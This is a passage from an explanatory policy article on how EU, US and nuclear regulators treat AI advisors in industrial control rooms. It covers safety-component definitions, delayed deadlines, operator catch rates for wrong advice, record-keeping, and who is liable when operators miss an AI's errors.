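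*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The supplier determines the intended purpose, and the recitals exclude systems meant solely for "user assistance" or for improving performance.

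The leak advisor would therefore meet the first test if its supplier sold it as accident prevention, but might not if the supplier sold it as an operator's assistant. The second test is harder to avoid because a wrong diagnosis could lead to a dangerous valve closure, although the supplier could argue that the operator, not the software, closed the valve.

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples. One is a system that predicts power cuts and warns a grid control centre, whose operators can then switch loads. The Commission does not consider this system high-risk, because it is one precaution among several, does not act by itself and only adds to the operators' options. The Commission also says that a mistaken warning would not cause a power cut.

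Other examples are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data seems to count as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown, but does not when it detects them for a human operator to check. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the conditions "a narrow gateway".

In its reasoning about the warning system, the Commission considers false warnings but overlooks missing ones. The damage in the 2003 blackout began when alarm software stopped giving alarms. The Commission might class that software differently because it was FirstEnergy's main alarm system, but this also overlooks that an extra warning system can become the main one in practice once operators rely on it.

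The reasoning is also close to circular. The system falls outside the rules on human oversight partly because a human oversees it, so nobody has to show that the oversight works. Yet under Article 14, automation bias matters most in systems that make recommendations to people.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) predate the July definition and may still change how they treat such cases. They are not binding, and companies could challenge them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

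### Later dates, and an exemption for older systems

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A supplier could therefore sell the first unit of a grid advisor in November 2027 and keep selling the same model unchanged for years without meeting Article 14.

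This could discourage improvements. Redesigning a poor panel to show readings the advisor ignored might count as a significant change and trigger the full duties, while leaving it alone would not. The effect will depend on which changes regulators treat as significant, and on whether those include retraining the model.

Since February 2025, suppliers and plants have had to address their staff's "AI literacy" for every AI system used at work, whether or not it is high-risk. The Omnibus softened this duty, so they must take measures that support literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. According to its recitals, strict obligations would not suit every kind of company and would burden small ones.

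The Omnibus also requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in aircraft and air traffic management. This duty falls on the Commission, so pilots and controllers will notice no difference until it issues those rules.

### Nuclear regulators

The NRC can already use NUREG-0711 to examine an AI advisor in its ordinary reviews of control-room changes. In September 2024, it and the Canadian and British nuclear regulators published a paper on developing AI systems for nuclear applications. The paper creates no new requirements, but advises developers and regulators to build on existing engineering and human factors practice, and to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and the consequences if it fails.

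The NRC told a workshop in September 2026 that it would "reformulate" its AI strategy within months, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Officials mostly discussed AI for the agency's own office work, such as helping inspectors spend less time on administration. Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, said that when plants use AI, the NRC needs to understand what the AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. She also said the NRC was evaluating where its regulatory approaches might need to change.

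Those sensible questions are about the software. For an advisor, the NRC would also need to ask how often crews notice the failure. NUREG-0711 doesn't tell applicants to include that rate in their pass criteria.

### American rules on pipelines and industrial computers

US pipeline rules are older but more demanding in one respect. The control-room management rules, issued in 2009, require companies that run gas and hazardous-liquid pipelines to check at least once a year that each controller's workload leaves enough time to analyse and react to incoming alarms. Companies must also review their safety alarms, limit fatigue, and use a simulator or tabletop exercise to train controllers to recognise abnormal conditions.

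The rules don't mention AI, but the yearly check would have to cover an AI advisor that gives controllers more to read. A company that counted only the time saved by correct advice would make the staffing mistake described earlier.

In December 2025, American and Australian cyber security agencies and partners in several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They ask owners of critical infrastructure to understand the risks, consider whether they need AI for the job at all, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. The guidance is voluntary. It is most useful as a list of questions for a supplier because, unlike a general policy on office AI, it covers the AI and the plant's control systems together.

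### Power companies take stock

New York's Public Service Commission issued an order on 17 September about utilities' use of AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The order gives electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will then compare those policies with commonly accepted governance frameworks.

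The order's definition of AI includes systems that make recommendations, so an advisor would have to appear on the list even if it doesn't operate any equipment. This is broader than the EU's approach. Utilities must respond to the order, but it doesn't yet require them to test anything. The concerns it lists include hallucinations and "functional brittleness", which in a control room would mean an advisor that works until conditions change.

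The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, has launched a voluntary initiative called SAFERai.power. More than 25 organisations have joined, including utilities, the grid operator PJM, the reliability body NERC, Microsoft and Nvidia. T&D World reports that the initiative will produce a framework of risks and failure modes, templates for suppliers and utilities to document a system's risks, and an open-source assessment toolkit. The toolkit is to be tiered, with closer assessment for riskier uses.

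The templates would be an obvious place to record how operators performed when the AI was wrong, but the announcement does not commit the members to this, and they include companies that sell AI and companies that want to use it. The members also have the simulators and the operators, though, and could pool test results that no single utility could collect.

### Two plants that would both comply

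An inspector who checks only for trained staff, a written policy on automation bias and a button for dismissing advice can miss large differences in how well operators catch the AI's errors. For example, two power plants with the same AI advisor could both meet these checks, even if operators at one plant caught 9 out of 10 errors in simulator runs with wrong advice and operators at the other caught only 3.

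The AI Act arguably already requires more. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a court could decide that catching 3 errors in 10 is not effective. Article 9 also requires suppliers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. But the supplier chooses the thresholds, and the Act does not explicitly require them to cover the operator as well as the software. Article 15 requires the supplier to declare the accuracy of the AI, which is less informative than the accuracy of the operator and the AI together.

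The Act sets a concrete procedure for one kind of system. When AI identifies a person remotely, for example from a camera image, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing. The rule does not specify how many false matches they should catch. In a control room, two people could satisfy a similar rule by checking the same flow meter, but if the meter is reading wrongly, the second check would not make the plant much safer.

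Regulators have reasons for not setting a number. The Act covers uses of AI ranging from hiring software to power grids, so it requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and leaves the details to technical standards. The NRC is still learning what applicants will propose.

The experiments partly support this caution. Catch rates varied so much between similar studies that a figure borrowed from one task would be arbitrary for another, and few plants could run enough trials to prove a very low miss rate. A plant could also reach a perfect catch rate by training its operators to reject all advice, including correct advice.

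Critics think the rules rely on oversight without checking that it works. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, conclude from cases in driving, aviation and missile defence that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents.

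Laux and Ruschemeier add that the awareness duty is hard to enforce, because showing that someone relied too much on an AI requires knowing what the right decision was. They want technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself as a risk.

Their point about enforcement is weaker for control rooms than for, say, asylum decisions, because somebody eventually finds a leaking pipe, and in a simulator the instructor knows where the leak is from the start. It is still hard to show that the advice caused a particular mistake, since some operators would have made it unaided.

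Regulators argue convincingly against setting a single number for every plant, but their argument doesn't justify letting plants measure nothing. A rule could require each plant to state the catch rate and wrong-override rate it needs for each kind of advice, test both in a simulator, and report the results with the number of trials. A small plant's estimates would be very uncertain, but the inspector would at least see how uncertain they were.

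### Records of what the advisor said

Measuring either rate in service requires records, which may be poor. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert saying that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. This is one person's judgement, but New York's inventory could show whether it is right.

For the charging leak, a useful record would contain more than the advice:

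| What to keep | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The software version and the readings it used | Whether the fault lay in a sensor or in the reasoning |
| The exact words and marks on the screen, with times | What the operator was told, and when |
| Other readings available at that moment | Whether contrary evidence existed |
| What the operator did, and a short reason given afterwards | Whether the operator followed the advice, rejected it or never saw it |
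| Where the leak turned out to be | Whether the advice was right |

A plant has to save a language model's actual output, because asking the same question again may produce a different answer. Someone also has to fill in the last row, often days later, because nobody can calculate a catch rate without it.

Article 26's six-month minimum is short for a plant that wants to learn from its advisor's mistakes. If an advisor makes one diagnosis a week and 1% are wrong, there is a 77% chance that six months of logs contain no wrong diagnosis. Such a plant should keep the records for as long as it uses the advisor.

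### Who answers for a missed error?

The rules that put a person in charge of a system also make that person easy to blame when it fails. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how British prosecutors wrongly charged 736 sub-postmasters with theft and fraud because people trusted a faulty accounting system despite strong evidence against it. The system was not AI, and the sub-postmasters used it rather than oversaw it, but the case shows how readily an organisation can blame its staff for a computer's mistake.

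American regulators have sometimes treated over-reliance on automation partly as a fault in the product. After examining nearly a thousand crashes, the US road safety agency found that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add more alerts, and by April 2024 the agency was investigating whether the update had worked. A nuclear or grid regulator could likewise treat operators' over-reliance on AI advice partly as a fault in the advice panel.

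The legal consequences in a control room depend on the industry and on national law. The AI Act's fines are aimed at suppliers and deploying companies, not at the employee on shift. But the NRC can suspend or revoke an American reactor operator's personal licence, and following the AI's recommendation would not automatically be a defence.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, will give injured people a stronger claim against suppliers. It treats software as a product, and a mistake by someone else, such as an operator, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The directive does not apply to nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, which generally make the company running the plant liable. It also does not protect operators from being disciplined at work.

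Blame can change how many of the AI's errors operators catch. In the earlier table of thresholds, an operator should catch about 75% of the errors when following wrong advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. But if the company punishes an avoidable shutdown as severely as a wrong valve closure, an operator who wants to avoid punishment will treat the two mistakes as equally bad and catch only about 32%. A plant that holds operators responsible for overseeing an AI advisor therefore has to accept some unnecessary shutdowns and say so in advance.
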